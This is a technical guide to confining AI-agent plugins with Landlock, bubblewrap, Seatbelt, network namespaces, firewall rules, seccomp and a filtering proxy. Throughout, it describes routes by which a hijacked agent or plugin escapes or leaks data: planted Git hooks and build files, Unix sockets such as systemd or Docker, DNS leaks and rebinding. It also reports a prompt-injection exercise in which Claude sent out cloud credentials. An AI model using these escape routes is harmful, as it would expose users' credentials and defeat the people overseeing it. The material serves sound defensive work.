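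The newest version is 12, according to Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the October 2026 edition of the manual by Landlock's creator. It has 17 file rights. They cover reading, writing, truncating and running files, listing directories, deleting files and directories, and creating each type of file. They also cover moving files between directories, sending control commands to devices, and connecting to Unix sockets. Several of these rights arrived in later versions, so the protection depends on the kernel:

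| Version | What it added for files and processes | Effect of an older version |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Moving or linking files between directories | Landlock refuses all such moves |
| 3 | Truncating files | Landlock can't prevent it |
| 5 | Control commands to devices | Landlock can't prevent them |
| 6 | Signals, and Unix sockets that have no file | Landlock can't prevent their use |
| 9 | Unix sockets that appear as files | Landlock can't prevent connections |
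| 12 | Capabilities and namespaces | Landlock can't limit their use |

Landlock versions 4 and 10 added rules for network ports. Version 12 is probably not in a finished kernel yet. Linux 7.3 was released on 18 October 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*), and the Landlock changes for that kernel go only as far as version 11. Linux 7.4 was still a release candidate in late November (Goodtech, *Linux 7.4*).

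A plugin can use a Unix socket to have a program outside the sandbox act for it. *Admin Hardening Options* warns that a process under Landlock could have the user's own systemd instance run a command with no restrictions. Its remedy is to disable users' systemd instances, which an administrator can do with one command. The guide, which describes kernels up to 6.11, also states that Landlock itself can't block the connection. Version 9 of Landlock can, but the warning still applies to older systems, such as the Ubuntu 24.04 machine in the Aegis tests, which ran kernel 6.8. On such a machine, the AppArmor profile and bubblewrap are worth adding.

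Salaün recommends that programs use whatever rights the running kernel supports. This makes sense for a program guarding against its own bugs. A launcher for untrusted plugins should instead require a minimum version and refuse to start the plugin on anything older. Otherwise, the same configuration protects one machine and leaves another partly open, with no visible difference.

Even in version 12, Landlock can't stop a process from looking up a file's size and dates or from changing its permissions and owner. Under the developer's own account, a confined Formatter could therefore change the permissions on the developer's private files, even though it couldn't open them. A separate account prevents this because only a file's owner or a privileged process can change its permissions. Landlock also doesn't restrict files that were already open, and it can't provide a private /tmp.

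Bubblewrap and Landlock work well together, but the launcher must build the file tree before applying Landlock, because a process with Landlock file restrictions can't change its mounts.

#### Seatbelt

macOS has no mount namespaces. Its built-in sandbox, Seatbelt, checks file operations against a profile, and the command `sandbox-exec` starts a program under one. A profile for Formatter on a Mac might contain these rules:

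```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-write*)
(allow file-write*
  (subpath "/Users/dev/work/app/src")
  (subpath "/Users/dev/work/app/tests")
  (subpath "/private/tmp/formatter")
  (literal "/dev/null"))
(deny file-read-data (subpath "/Users"))
(allow file-read-data (subpath "/Users/dev/work/app"))
```

Where two rules conflict, the later one applies. This profile blocks writing except to four places, and blocks reading the contents of every user's home directory except for the project. Formatter can still look up the size and dates of files in the home directory, because many programs need this to work out where they are running.

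The profile falls short of the target policy because it leaves the rest of the disk readable, including external drives. A profile can deny all reading except from listed paths, but Mac programs depend on many system files, and identifying them takes trial and error. Apple has marked `sandbox-exec` as deprecated and publishes no full reference for the profile language. Agent vendors use Seatbelt anyway because macOS offers no close substitute for confining command-line programs.

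### Reading everything or only what is listed

Many agent sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading. By default, a shell command in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user adds, but it can read almost the entire computer. Anthropic warns that the readable files include credential files and that the sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect. This policy is popular because developer tools read from many places. A compiler may need headers, a package cache and a configuration file in the home directory, and hiding any of these breaks the build.

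This policy does the most damage in the home directory. A developer's home typically contains SSH keys in .ssh, cloud keys in .aws, and package-registry and Git passwords in files such as .npmrc and .git-credentials, alongside harmless configuration that tools need. A sandbox can block the best-known file and folder names, but new tools keep adding their own, and no vendor can know that a particular developer keeps keys in a folder called custom_vault.

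Zhao compared the two policies in the Aegis tests. A model of existing agent sandboxes, which blocked a list of credential directories, stopped six of ten attempts to read credentials. It missed .npmrc, .pypirc, .netrc and .git-credentials. The paper names only three blocked directories, which can't account for all six successes, so the exact score is doubtful. On Linux, Aegis mounts an empty directory over the home directory and then adds back a few toolchain folders. This stopped all ten attempts, including one to read a file in custom_vault.

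Aegis also stopped all ten on macOS, but that result is less impressive because its Seatbelt profile blocks a list of names that includes custom_vault. The Mac test therefore doesn't show that the profile would protect a folder its author hadn't thought of. The Linux design would protect such a folder because it hides everything except what is listed.

Claude Code users can get most of this benefit by denying reads across the home directory and then allowing reads of the project, since the narrower path takes priority. If the allowed path is written as a dot, it stands for the project in the project's settings file, but in the user's own settings file it stands for ~/.claude, and the project stays blocked. A newer setting blocks reads outside the working directories without any path rules. These settings cover only shell commands, so a local MCP server such as Tracker needs its own sandbox.

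A broad read policy is risky for Formatter even though it has no network connection. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that file and network limits depend on each other, because a hijacked agent can send out SSH keys if there are no network limits, and can escape and get network access if there are no file limits. A network block alone is even weaker for a plugin, since Formatter could still leak a key through its replies to the agent.

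Plugins are also easier than agents to restrict this way. An agent may run any tool its task calls for, but Formatter runs one program with stable needs. An administrator can start with the short list, check which files Formatter fails to open and add those it has good reason to read.

### Why a writable project is a risk

A plugin that can write only to the project can still affect the rest of the machine, because other programs later run or trust files from the project:

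| File in the project | Program that uses it later |
|---|---|
| .git/hooks and .git/config | Git, during ordinary commands such as a commit |
| .vscode and .idea | The code editor, for tasks and settings |
| .mcp.json and the .claude directory | Claude Code, for plugins, hooks and permissions |
| .envrc | The tool direnv, when it loads the project's environment |
| Makefile, package.json, build.rs | Build tools and package managers |
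| .github/workflows | GitHub's build service, after a push |

These programs usually run with the developer's full rights, or with the build service's credentials. Agent programs have also acted on such files too early. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, a repository's settings file defined a hook, which Claude Code ran at startup before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's configuration.

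#### Protected paths

Claude Code's sandbox stops shell commands from writing to Git hooks, editor settings and similar files inside the project. It also protects Claude Code's own settings, skills and plugin configuration in the directories above the project, as well as most of ~/.claude. The user can't exempt individual paths and can lift the protection only by turning off file isolation altogether.

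If a directory has entries named HEAD, objects and refs at its top level, Git can treat the directory itself as a repository and take hooks and settings from it. The sandbox therefore blocks writes to entries with those names. On Linux, it also deletes any that appear while a command is running.

The protection sometimes blocks normal work. If another branch has a different version of a protected file, `git checkout` fails inside the sandbox, so the developer has to run it outside.

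These rules apply to a plugin only if it also runs in a sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program whose command is `srt`, can wrap a single MCP server. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. At the top level of the project, it always blocks writes to .git/hooks, .mcp.json, shell startup files, and Claude Code's directories for commands and agents. It also blocks writes to .git/config unless the user allows them. A rule that denies writing always overrides one that allows it.

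The runtime's protection differs between the two systems:

| | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| When it decides what to block | At each write | Once, at launch |
| Repositories inside the project at launch | Protected | Protected if a shallow scan finds them |
| Repositories that appear later | Protected | Not protected |

The Linux gap is larger for plugins than for shell commands. Claude Code starts a new sandbox with a fresh list for each shell command, but a plugin process may run all day with the list from its launch. If the developer clones another repository into the project after that launch, a plugin with write access to the project can change the new repository's hooks until the plugin restarts. Anthropic advises users to review the writable paths after an unattended run and, on Linux, anything the session created.

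The built-in denials also leave out other files from which Claude Code loads configuration, so users have to deny those themselves. They should also give each plugin its own settings file through the `--settings` option. The runtime refuses to start if that file is missing or invalid. Without the option, if the default file is missing, the runtime starts with its strict built-in limits.

#### Build files and source code

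No list of protected paths can cover every file that other programs run. Zhao's model of existing sandboxes made .git, .envrc and .github read-only, which stopped six of ten attempts to plant a file that would later run automatically. The other four targeted build.rs, Makefile, package.json and Cargo's configuration. A coding agent often has good reason to edit these files, so a general-purpose sandbox can't simply block them.

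Formatter has no such reason, and because it is limited to src and tests, it can't change the build files at the top of the project. It can still create or change build files inside src and rewrite the source code.

One remedy is to let the plugin write to a copy. Aegis gives each agent its own copy of the project and changes the original only when the agent submits its work. If the changes touch hooks, build files or similar paths, it asks a person to approve them. In the tests, all ten planted files triggered this request. The protection depends on people reading what they approve, and Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests.

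A formatter's output is well suited to an automatic check because formatting should change a program's layout but not its meaning. A trusted program outside the sandbox can parse each file before and after formatting and reject any change to the structure. The Python formatter Black checks its own output in a similar way, but the check on an untrusted plugin has to run where the plugin can't alter it.

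### Difficult cases in file rules

#### Denied paths inside a writable directory

The three mechanisms differ in how they protect a subdirectory of a writable directory. With bubblewrap, the launcher mounts the project as writable and then mounts .git over itself as read-only. The plugin can't rename .git out of the way, because the kernel doesn't let it rename a mount point. In a Seatbelt profile, a later rule can deny writing to .git.

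Landlock rules can only grant access, so if one rule allows writing to the whole project, no other rule in the same ruleset can exclude .git. A second ruleset can narrow the first, but it would still have to list every writable directory. Salaün recommends granting access as far down the directory tree as possible, so Formatter's rules should allow writing to src and tests but never to the directory above them.

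#### Files that don't exist yet

A bind mount needs an existing file or directory, and a Landlock rule needs one that the launcher can open, so neither can directly protect a .mcp.json that doesn't exist yet. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox works around this by placing an empty, read-only file at the protected path while a command runs and removing it afterwards. If Claude Code is killed before it removes the file, the file stays there and may later prevent Claude Code from saving its own settings at that path. With a plugin that runs for hours, these placeholders would stay in the project the whole time.

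Making the parent directory read-only avoids the problem, since the plugin can't create anything in it. Seatbelt doesn't have the problem because its rules match paths, whether or not a file exists there.

On Linux, the sandbox runtime also ignores a write permission for a path that doesn't exist, so an administrator should create Tracker's state directory before the first launch.

#### Symbolic links

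A symbolic link is a file that points to another path. If a program checks only whether a requested path begins with the project's path, a link inside the project can lead it to a file elsewhere. Anthropic found this problem in Cowork and concluded that a program must follow all links and then check the resulting path. Even then, the link could change after the check but before the program opens the file. On Linux, a program can prevent this by opening the file with the system call `openat2`, which can be set to fail if the path leads outside a given directory.

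The kernel's own mechanisms don't have this gap. Landlock and Seatbelt check the file that a link leads to. Under bubblewrap, the kernel looks up the link's target inside the new directory tree, where a file from the home directory doesn't exist.

Links can still give a plugin unintended access when the launcher sets up the rules. Bubblewrap follows links when it mounts a directory, so if src were a link to another directory, Formatter would get write access to that directory. The policy above prevents Formatter from replacing src with such a link, because src's parent directory is read-only.

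On macOS, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp. Seatbelt resolves links before it compares a path with its rules, so a rule for /tmp has no effect and the profile has to name /private/tmp. Some people keep their Claude Code configuration in a separate repository and make ~/.claude a link to it. Claude Code's macOS sandbox then protects both the link's path and the directory it points to.

#### Temporary directories

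All accounts normally share /tmp, so a plugin may be able to read other programs' files there or connect to their sockets, and it can leave files for other programs to find. The private /tmp in the bubblewrap command prevents this. With Landlock or Seatbelt, the launcher has to create a directory for each plugin, allow writing only there and set the environment variable TMPDIR to that directory, since most programs use TMPDIR to choose where to put temporary files.

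A private directory also prevents harmless sharing. If the agent writes a file to its own temporary directory and passes the path to Formatter, Formatter won't find it. Claude Code has the same problem between commands inside and outside its sandbox, and Anthropic recommends exchanging such files through the working directory.

#### Writing without deleting

Cowork offers three kinds of access to a folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The third is useful when a person wants an agent to add documents to a folder without deleting any. Administrators can also limit which folders users may share with Cowork.

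A bind mount is either read-only or writable, so it can't allow writing while blocking deletion. Landlock can, because it has separate rights for deleting files and directories. With ordinary Unix permissions, the sticky bit has a similar effect. In a sticky directory that the developer owns, Formatter's account can delete and rename only its own files.

Both methods interfere with formatters that write a temporary file and rename it over the original. Under Landlock, renaming a file requires the right to delete, and in a sticky directory Formatter can't replace a file that the developer owns. Formatter would have to write to the existing file instead.

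Blocking deletion doesn't protect a file's contents, because a plugin that can write to the file can also erase them. Landlock has a separate right for truncating files, but Salaün advises granting or refusing it together with the right to write, because many ordinary ways of saving a file need both. To recover from a bad write, the developer needs a commit or backup that Formatter can't change. Committed work can be restored from Git's history as long as .git stays read-only.

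## Deciding on internet access and blocking it in the operating system

Network limits determine where a plugin can send the data that its file limits let it read. One option in the bubblewrap command for Formatter cut the plugin off from every network. Tracker wouldn't work under that option, and a plugin that fetches web pages needs more access than Tracker does. An administrator therefore has to choose between no network, a list of permitted destinations (an allowlist) and the open internet for each plugin.

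### Choosing how much access to give

Four questions settle most cases, in this order:

1. Does the task need a connection? Many programs go online only to check for updates or report usage, and they work without it.
2. Can someone install and update the plugin beforehand? A launch command that downloads the newest release at every start makes an offline plugin look as if it needs the internet.
3. What private data can the plugin read? This includes whatever the agent passes to it.
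4. Can the administrator name the destinations? "Any Git host" isn't a useful answer, because an attacker can open an account on one.

If the task itself doesn't need a connection, the plugin gets no network access. If the task needs to reach named destinations, the plugin gets an allowlist of them, and the third answer shows how much data they could receive. A plugin should have open internet access only if it can't read anything private.

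According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex installs a project's dependencies during a setup phase with network access. The agent then works offline by default. Secrets that the user configures are available during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent starts.

| | Formatter | Tracker | Web-page fetcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a connection | No | Yes | Yes |
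| Can be installed beforehand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private data it can read | The project | The project, its state, one token | Only what the agent passes to it |
| Destinations | None | api.tracker.example | Any public website |
| Access | No network | One listed host | Open internet, but no local addresses |

The fetcher takes a URL and returns the page's text. It doesn't need the project, the home directory or any credentials, so a hijacked fetcher has little to steal. But a hijacked agent can still use it to leak data by putting a secret in the URL of a site that the attacker controls. Live pages can also carry new instructions from an attacker to the agent. Codex's built-in web search reduces this related risk by defaulting to stored pages from an index that OpenAI maintains. A fetcher could do the same where stored pages are recent enough, and the attacker's site would then not receive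 the request.

#### Splitting a plugin

Some plugins need access to both private data and the open internet. Suppose a documentation plugin reads the project to see which libraries it uses, then fetches their manuals from whatever sites host them. If it runs as a single process, it could send the source code anywhere.

The developer can split the plugin into a reader, which can read the project but has no network access, and a fetcher, which can use the internet but can't read the project. The reader sends the fetcher a list of library names and version numbers. Before the list reaches the fetcher, a small trusted program should check that each item names a published library and a plausible version, because a hijacked reader could otherwise send the source code. The checked list still reveals which libraries the project uses, but that is a much smaller leak than the source code.

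### Why file limits and network limits need each other

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, which had neither a network block nor a file boundary, a pasted prompt got Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The company's engineers concluded that only limits in the environment would have prevented this, and they note that a human contractor given the same script would also have sent the credentials. A network block would have stopped the request whatever its purpose, and a file boundary would have kept the credentials out of reach. All 25 runs used one prompt, so the result isn't a general failure rate, but the engineers' conclusion doesn't depend on the rate because a single successful attack exposes the credentials.

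Either limit would have stopped this attack, but with only one in place, the attack succeeds if that limit fails. Under its current defaults, Claude Code's sandbox would let a shell command read the credentials and would then ask the user whether to allow a connection to the unfamiliar host. An employee who had just pasted in the prompt might well approve it.

A network block may not last without file limits. Claude Code has a setting that turns off file isolation and keeps the network limits, but Anthropic warns that a command could then widen its own access on the next run. An offline Formatter with write access to .bashrc could add a command that uploads the project when the developer next opens a terminal.

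### Why proxy variables are not enough

The environment variables HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY contain the address of a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. Setting them to a dead address doesn't reliably block a plugin's internet access, because following them is a convention that the operating system doesn't enforce.

Tools such as curl, pip, npm and Git follow the proxy environment variables. Anthropic notes that Node.js's built-in `fetch` ignores them by default, although Node 24 and later can be configured to use them. Most database drivers and plain SSH also ignore them. A hostile plugin can open its own connection, which is why OpenAI moved Codex's offline commands on Windows to a separate account. Once the operating system has blocked every other route, the variables are useful for directing ordinary programs to the one that remains.

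### An empty network namespace

A network namespace gives a process its own network devices, routing tables, firewall rules and port numbers, according to Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)*. A new one contains only a loopback device, which a process uses to connect to its own machine. Inside it, Formatter has no route to other machines, so its attempts to connect to them fail immediately. Its localhost is also separate from the developer's, so it can't reach a database listening there.

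Bubblewrap creates such a namespace with `--unshare-net`, which `--unshare-all` includes. Codex uses the same option on Linux when a command has no network access, according to *linux sandbox*, the documentation for that part of Codex. Root can create a network namespace directly, and an ordinary user can create one through a user namespace if the distribution allows user namespaces.

The plugin's child processes start in the same namespace. They can create new namespaces, but those are just as empty, and they can't return to the host's namespace without privileges that the plugin doesn't have. Connections that were open before the plugin entered the namespace keep working, so the launcher has to close them. The namespace also doesn't block Unix sockets that appear as files.

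The software that sets up the namespace can fail too. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in Anthropic's sandbox runtime before version 0.0.16. If the policy listed no allowed domains, the runtime did not properly enforce the network sandbox, and code inside could make requests outside it. Formatter needs a policy with no allowed domains, so an administrator should test the block by trying to connect from inside the sandbox to an external address and a local port that are both reachable from outside the sandbox.

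macOS has no network namespaces, but Seatbelt can refuse network access. The file profile for Formatter began by allowing everything by default, so it leaves the network open until someone adds the line `(deny network*)`.

### Firewall rules for one account

If each plugin has its own account, a firewall can block that account and leave the developer's other programs alone. On Linux, the packet filter nftables can match outgoing packets by the user ID of the socket that sent them. These rules cover both example plugins:

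```
table inet plugins {
  chain output {
    type filter hook output priority 0; policy accept;
    meta skuid 2001 reject
    meta skuid 2002 ip daddr 127.0.0.1 tcp dport 3128 accept
    meta skuid 2002 reject
  }
}
```

The first rule blocks all of Formatter's traffic, including connections to localhost. The other two let Tracker connect only to port 3128 on the same machine. A filtering proxy would listen there, forward Tracker's connections to hosts on the allowlist and refuse the rest. `inet` applies the rules to both IPv4 and IPv6. With `reject`, the plugin gets an error immediately, whereas `drop` would leave it waiting. The nftables wiki's *Matching packet metainformation* shows that rules can use account names instead of numeric user IDs.

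Loading the rules requires administrator rights. Once loaded, they apply to every process running under the account, including child processes, and the plugin needs no special configuration. They also work on machines that don't allow user namespaces.

Unlike an empty namespace, a firewall leaves the network open when it fails. If the rules don't load at startup, or another tool clears them, Formatter has full internet access and nobody gets an error. Rules can also have no effect if they are in the wrong place. In a discussion of the nftables manual, Miettinen (2022) noted that the kernel silently accepts user-ID rules for incoming traffic even though they don't work reliably there.

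A plugin can avoid the rules in several ways:

- **It uses a socket that another account created.** The kernel code that Neira Ayuso (2020) patched takes the user ID from credentials stored with the socket. If the agent program opens a connection and hands it to Formatter, the packets still count as the developer's.
- **It runs under another ID.** Many distributions give each ordinary new account a range of extra user IDs for containers. A plugin can use one of these to send traffic that the rule doesn't match. A system account normally has no such range, and the no-new-privileges flag blocks the helper program that assigns the IDs.
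- **It gets another program to send the data.** A local name resolver looks up addresses under its own account. If Formatter could reach the resolver, it could ask for a name with stolen data in it, and the query would travel to the attacker's name server.

The last of these is why the rules above don't exempt localhost, although the sample rules in *Admin Hardening Options* do. That guide's policy already allows general web access, so the resolver adds little risk there, but copying the exemption here would weaken the block on Formatter.

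### Address filters for a group of processes

Linux can also sort processes into control groups, or cgroups. A child process starts in its parent's group, so a filter on the group covers all of the plugin's processes without a separate user account. An administrator can match the group in a firewall rule or attach a small filter program to the group. Systemd's address settings use such a program.

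*Admin Hardening Options* recommends firewall rules of this kind for machines that an administrator manages. Its example leaves the web open but blocks SSH connections, the cloud metadata address and two ranges of internal addresses. It blocks SSH because an agent could use it to get a shell outside its sandbox. The example needs correcting before use because it gives the group's depth as level 2 when the path is four levels deep. As written, the rules would probably match nothing, and the traffic they are meant to block would be accepted by default. An administrator also has to reload the rules whenever systemd deletes and recreates the group, because nftables records the group's internal number rather than its name.

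The guide classes this method as one that users and agents can't bypass. That seems to overstate the protection when the plugin runs under the developer's account, as in the example. The developer's service manager owns that part of the cgroup tree, so a plugin could move itself to another cgroup or ask the service manager to start a program in one. To prevent this, the sandbox has to hide both the service manager's socket and the cgroup file system.

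Address filters are poorly suited to enforcing the allowlist that Tracker needs. The service's address may change, and if a large hosting network serves api.tracker.example, thousands of unrelated sites may share the same address. Address filters work much better for blocking known local address ranges.

### Limits on socket types

Before connecting, a program requests a socket from the kernel and passes a number for the address family, such as IPv4, IPv6 or Unix. Seccomp can check that number, so a launcher can refuse all internet sockets. Seccomp can't distinguish destinations, for the same reason it can't distinguish file paths.

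The launcher needs no administrator rights, and child processes inherit the filter and can't remove it. The filter should list the permitted socket types and refuse the rest, because Linux has dozens, including one for communication between a virtual machine and its host.

The filter covers only new sockets, so the launcher still has to close inherited ones. The filter also has to refuse `io_uring`, a newer kernel interface that lets a program create and connect sockets without making the calls the filter checks. On Intel and AMD machines, the filter should refuse 32-bit system calls too, because an older form of the socket call passes the type through memory, where the filter can't read it.

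The same method can block Unix sockets. According to *linux sandbox*, when Codex gives a command network access through a proxy, it puts the command in an empty network namespace, sets up a bridge to the proxy and then uses seccomp to refuse new Unix sockets and socket pairs. This can break software such as Node.js, which uses socket pairs to exchange data with its child processes. In Claude Code, the filter for Unix sockets is an optional package on Linux. Without it, the sandbox still starts but doesn't block those sockets.

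### What Landlock can block

Landlock can restrict network access by port. Landlock's fourth newsletter reports that it gained TCP rules in Linux 6.7, and Mickaël Salaün's *Landlock update for v7.2-rc1* added UDP rules in Linux 7.2. To block TCP and UDP access for Formatter, a launcher lists both in the ruleset and adds no rules that permit them.

Port rules can't express Tracker's policy. A rule that allows port 443 allows connections to that port on any machine. Allowing only a proxy's port doesn't force Tracker to use the proxy either, because an attacker's server can listen on the same port. The example in Salaün's manual opens port 53 for name lookups, and a plugin with that rule could send data to any server listening on port 53.

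Even a complete ban on TCP doesn't cover related protocols such as Multipath TCP. An early version of the feature did restrict them, but the developers treated this as a bug and removed the restriction. Multipath TCP falls back to ordinary TCP when the other side doesn't support it, so on a machine where it is enabled, a hostile plugin can use it to contact ordinary web servers. The launcher can prevent this with a seccomp filter that refuses internet sockets, or with an empty network namespace.

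The plugin's developer also shouldn't control the program that applies such limits. The attacker who planted a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024 also disabled the tool's own use of Landlock, according to Landlock.

### Local routes out of the sandbox

A plugin doesn't need a direct internet connection if a program on the same machine or network will act for it. The controls differ most in how they handle these routes:

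| Route | Empty network namespace | Firewall rule for the account | Seccomp filter on socket types | Landlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services on localhost | Blocks | Blocks, unless the rule exempts localhost | Blocks only by refusing all internet sockets | Blocks by port |
| Cloud metadata and the local network | Blocks | Blocks by address | Blocks only by refusing all internet sockets | Blocks by port, on every machine alike |
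| Unix sockets that appear as files | No effect | No effect | Blocks only by refusing all Unix sockets | Blocks by path, from version 9 |
| Abstract Unix sockets | Blocks | No effect | Blocks only by refusing all Unix sockets | Blocks, from version 6 |

#### Local addresses

Programs on localhost often skip authentication because their developers assume that only the user can connect. Anthropic gives the example of a debugger, which a sandboxed command could use to run code outside the sandbox. On macOS, Claude Code has a setting that lets commands use localhost, but it opens every port. On Linux, the setting has no effect because each command has its own localhost.

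A plugin with open internet access, such as the web-page fetcher, needs a filter that blocks local destinations. Blocking only 127.0.0.1 isn't enough, because the machine's services may also listen on its local network address. The filter should also cover the private ranges (10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16), the link-local range that contains the metadata address 169.254.169.254, and the IPv6 equivalents.

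*Locked-down defences* describes a sandbox for Claude Code that has done most of this by default since June 2026. The sandbox gives Claude its own network namespace and connects it to the internet with pasta, a tool that works without root. Routes inside the namespace discard traffic to private and link-local addresses, except to devices the user has listed. If pasta or another required tool is missing, Claude doesn't start. By default, pasta can forward connections from the namespace to services on the host's localhost, so anyone copying the design should check its settings.

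#### Unix sockets

Unix sockets carry no network packets, so firewalls don't see them. Besides those of Docker and the user's service manager, several give access to powerful programs:

- On a desktop that uses the older X11 system, a connected program can record keystrokes and type into other windows, including a terminal.
- The SSH agent's socket lets a program log in to other machines with the user's keys without reading them.
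- In WSL2, the Linux environment on Windows, a socket passes requests to launch Windows programs to the host.

A separate account closes many of these routes. The service manager's socket is in a directory that only the developer can enter, and connecting to the Docker socket normally requires membership of a particular group. But some sockets accept connections from any account, including the system message bus's socket and, on many distributions, the name resolver's. A plugin in an empty network namespace could still leak data through name lookups if it could reach the resolver's socket.

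The file tree built for Formatter avoids this problem because it leaves out /run, where most of these sockets are. But a socket inside the project directory would still be reachable, even with the directory mounted read-only, because connecting to a socket doesn't count as changing a file.

Abstract Unix sockets have a name but no file, so file permissions and hidden directories don't block access to them. X11 servers have often offered one. An empty network namespace blocks them, and so does Landlock from Linux 6.12 onwards, according to Landlock's fifth newsletter. Landlock can't make an exception for a single abstract socket, but since Linux 7.1 it can do so for sockets that appear as files. An Ubuntu 24.04 machine with kernel 6.8 therefore has Landlock's TCP rules but none of its controls on UDP or Unix sockets.

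macOS has an additional route in Apple Events, the messages with which one application controls another. Claude Code's sandbox blocks them by default, because a command that can send them can launch other applications outside the sandbox. The Seatbelt profile for Formatter needs its own rule against them, `(deny appleevent-send)`.

When a plugin needs a local service, an administrator can often give it access to a single socket instead of all of localhost. PostgreSQL, for example, can listen on a Unix socket, and the launcher can mount just that socket's directory into the plugin's file tree. The plugin should then have its own database account, because that account's permissions determine what the plugin can do once connected.

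## Allowing selected destinations through a proxy

Tracker needs to reach one internet host, api.tracker.example. The kernel's firewall rules can't match that name because packets carry numeric addresses. A filtering proxy can match it because a plugin has to give the proxy the destination's hostname.

### Why an address can't replace a name

Linux firewall tools accept a host name in a rule, but they look it up only once, when they load the rule, and keep only the address. The rule stops working when the service moves to a new address. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of securing AI agents in healthcare, lists this among the difficulties of its allowlists, since administrators have to keep updating the rules as addresses at hosting networks change.

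Shared addresses are the more serious problem. *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* found that in February 2025 only 0.2% of domains under .com, .net and .org had an address to themselves. The figure was 9% among the million most popular domains, and one Squarespace address served nearly 10 million domains. In 2022, Austrian courts ordered internet providers to block a set of addresses that turned out to belong to Cloudflare, which delivers websites for other companies, and people in Austria lost access to thousands of unrelated sites. An allowlist that includes the shared address of api.tracker.example also permits every other site at that address, and an attacker may be able to rent one.

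Some firewalls accept domain names in their rules and keep the matching addresses up to date. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container platform Kubernetes, calls address rules insufficient and requires rules based on domain names, such as those of Cilium, a networking tool. Cilium watches the answers to name lookups and allows connections to the addresses they contain. The rules keep working when a site's address changes, but they also allow connections to other sites at the same address.

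### One request from Tracker, step by step

Tracker runs in an empty network namespace, and the launcher mounts a single Unix socket into its file tree. The proxy listens on that socket from outside. Few programs can use a proxy through a Unix socket, so a small relay inside the sandbox listens on a local port and copies the data across. The end of Tracker's bubblewrap command might be:

```
  --ro-bind /run/plugin-proxy/tracker /run/proxy \
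  --setenv HTTPS_PROXY http://127.0.0.1:3128 \
  /opt/tracker/bin/start
```

The start script runs the relay and then Tracker:

```
#!/bin/sh
socat TCP-LISTEN:3128,bind=127.0.0.1,fork UNIX-CONNECT:/run/proxy/egress.sock &
exec /opt/tracker/bin/tracker
```

Suppose Tracker now wants a list of tickets.

1. Tracker's HTTP library reads HTTPS_PROXY, connects to port 3128 and sends `CONNECT api.tracker.example:443`. It doesn't look up the address.
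2. The relay passes the request through the Unix socket to the proxy.
3. The proxy identifies the plugin by the socket the request came through, and loads Tracker's allowlist.
4. It compares the requested name and port with the allowlist. If nothing matches, it returns the HTTP error 403 and stops.
5. It looks up the address of api.tracker.example.
6. It refuses to continue if the address is local.
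7. It connects to the address and tells Tracker's library that the connection is ready.
8. Tracker sets up encryption with the web service through this connection and checks the service's certificate. The proxy copies encrypted data in both directions and can't read it.

#### Identifying the plugin

Each plugin should have its own socket, and the launcher should mount only that one in the plugin's sandbox. Aegis OS, a research sandbox, leaves other sandboxes' sockets visible on Linux, so it gives each sandbox a random token that must be presented on every connection. This prevents one agent from using another's permissions.

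An administrator can also skip the namespace and use the firewall rules for Tracker's account, which allow connections only to port 3128 on the same machine. *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in locked-down environments, used this arrangement with a fixed list of 205 domains. The firewall refused direct connections from programs that ignored the proxy and from their child processes. But any local account can normally connect to such a port, so a proxy that serves several plugins needs a password or a separate port and firewall rule for each.

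#### Matching the name

The same host name can be written in several ways, so Codex converts entries to lower case and removes surrounding spaces, a final dot and simple port numbers before comparing them, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. The meaning of wildcards varies between products. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not example.com itself, while `**.example.com` covers both. In Claude Code's sandbox, an entry without a port allows every port on that host. Tracker's list should contain only `api.tracker.example:443`.

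#### Refusing local addresses

The name check alone doesn't keep a plugin away from local services, because whoever runs a domain can point it at any address, including 127.0.0.1 or the cloud metadata address. A plugin that asks for such a name would get the proxy to connect to a service the plugin can't reach itself. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, calls this DNS rebinding, after the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into addresses.

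Codex blocks any hostname that resolves to a private address. Claude Code's proxy blocks the machine's own addresses and the metadata address but allows company-internal ranges such as 10.0.0.0/8, since developers often need internal servers. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to any address that an allowed hostname resolved to. Tracker's service is public, so Codex's stricter rule suits it.

The proxy also has to connect to the address it checked. If it looks up the name a second time, the domain's name server can return a public address for the check and a local one for the connection. OpenAI describes Codex's check as best-effort for this reason and recommends a lower-level control where hostile name servers are a concern. One such control is a firewall rule that blocks the proxy's account from reaching local address ranges, with an exception for the name resolver. The risk is small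 for Tracker, because the attacker would have to control the name servers of tracker.example, but much larger for the web-page fetcher, which accepts any public name.

A plugin could escape the sandbox through the proxy itself. On macOS, Codex's proxy can forward requests to Unix sockets, and one of Vaughan's sample configurations opens the Docker socket this way. Access to that socket would give a plugin control of the machine.

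### What stops working

Programs that ignore the proxy settings can't connect at all, even to a permitted host. On Linux, they report that the network is unreachable or that they can't resolve the host's name. A program that uses the proxy but requests a forbidden host receives a 403 instead, so the error helps to identify the cause of the failure.

Most database drivers fail in the first way. If the plugin needs one known database, the launcher can add a second relay that leads only to that server and port. The driver then connects to a local port, and the plugin can't choose a different destination. The tool proxychains can redirect some other programs by intercepting their network calls. Programs that it can't redirect stay offline.

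A SOCKS5 proxy can carry any TCP connection, not only HTTP, if the program supports SOCKS5. The proxy setting should begin with `socks5h`, which leaves the hostname lookup to the proxy. With plain `socks5`, many programs try to look up the hostname themselves and fail.

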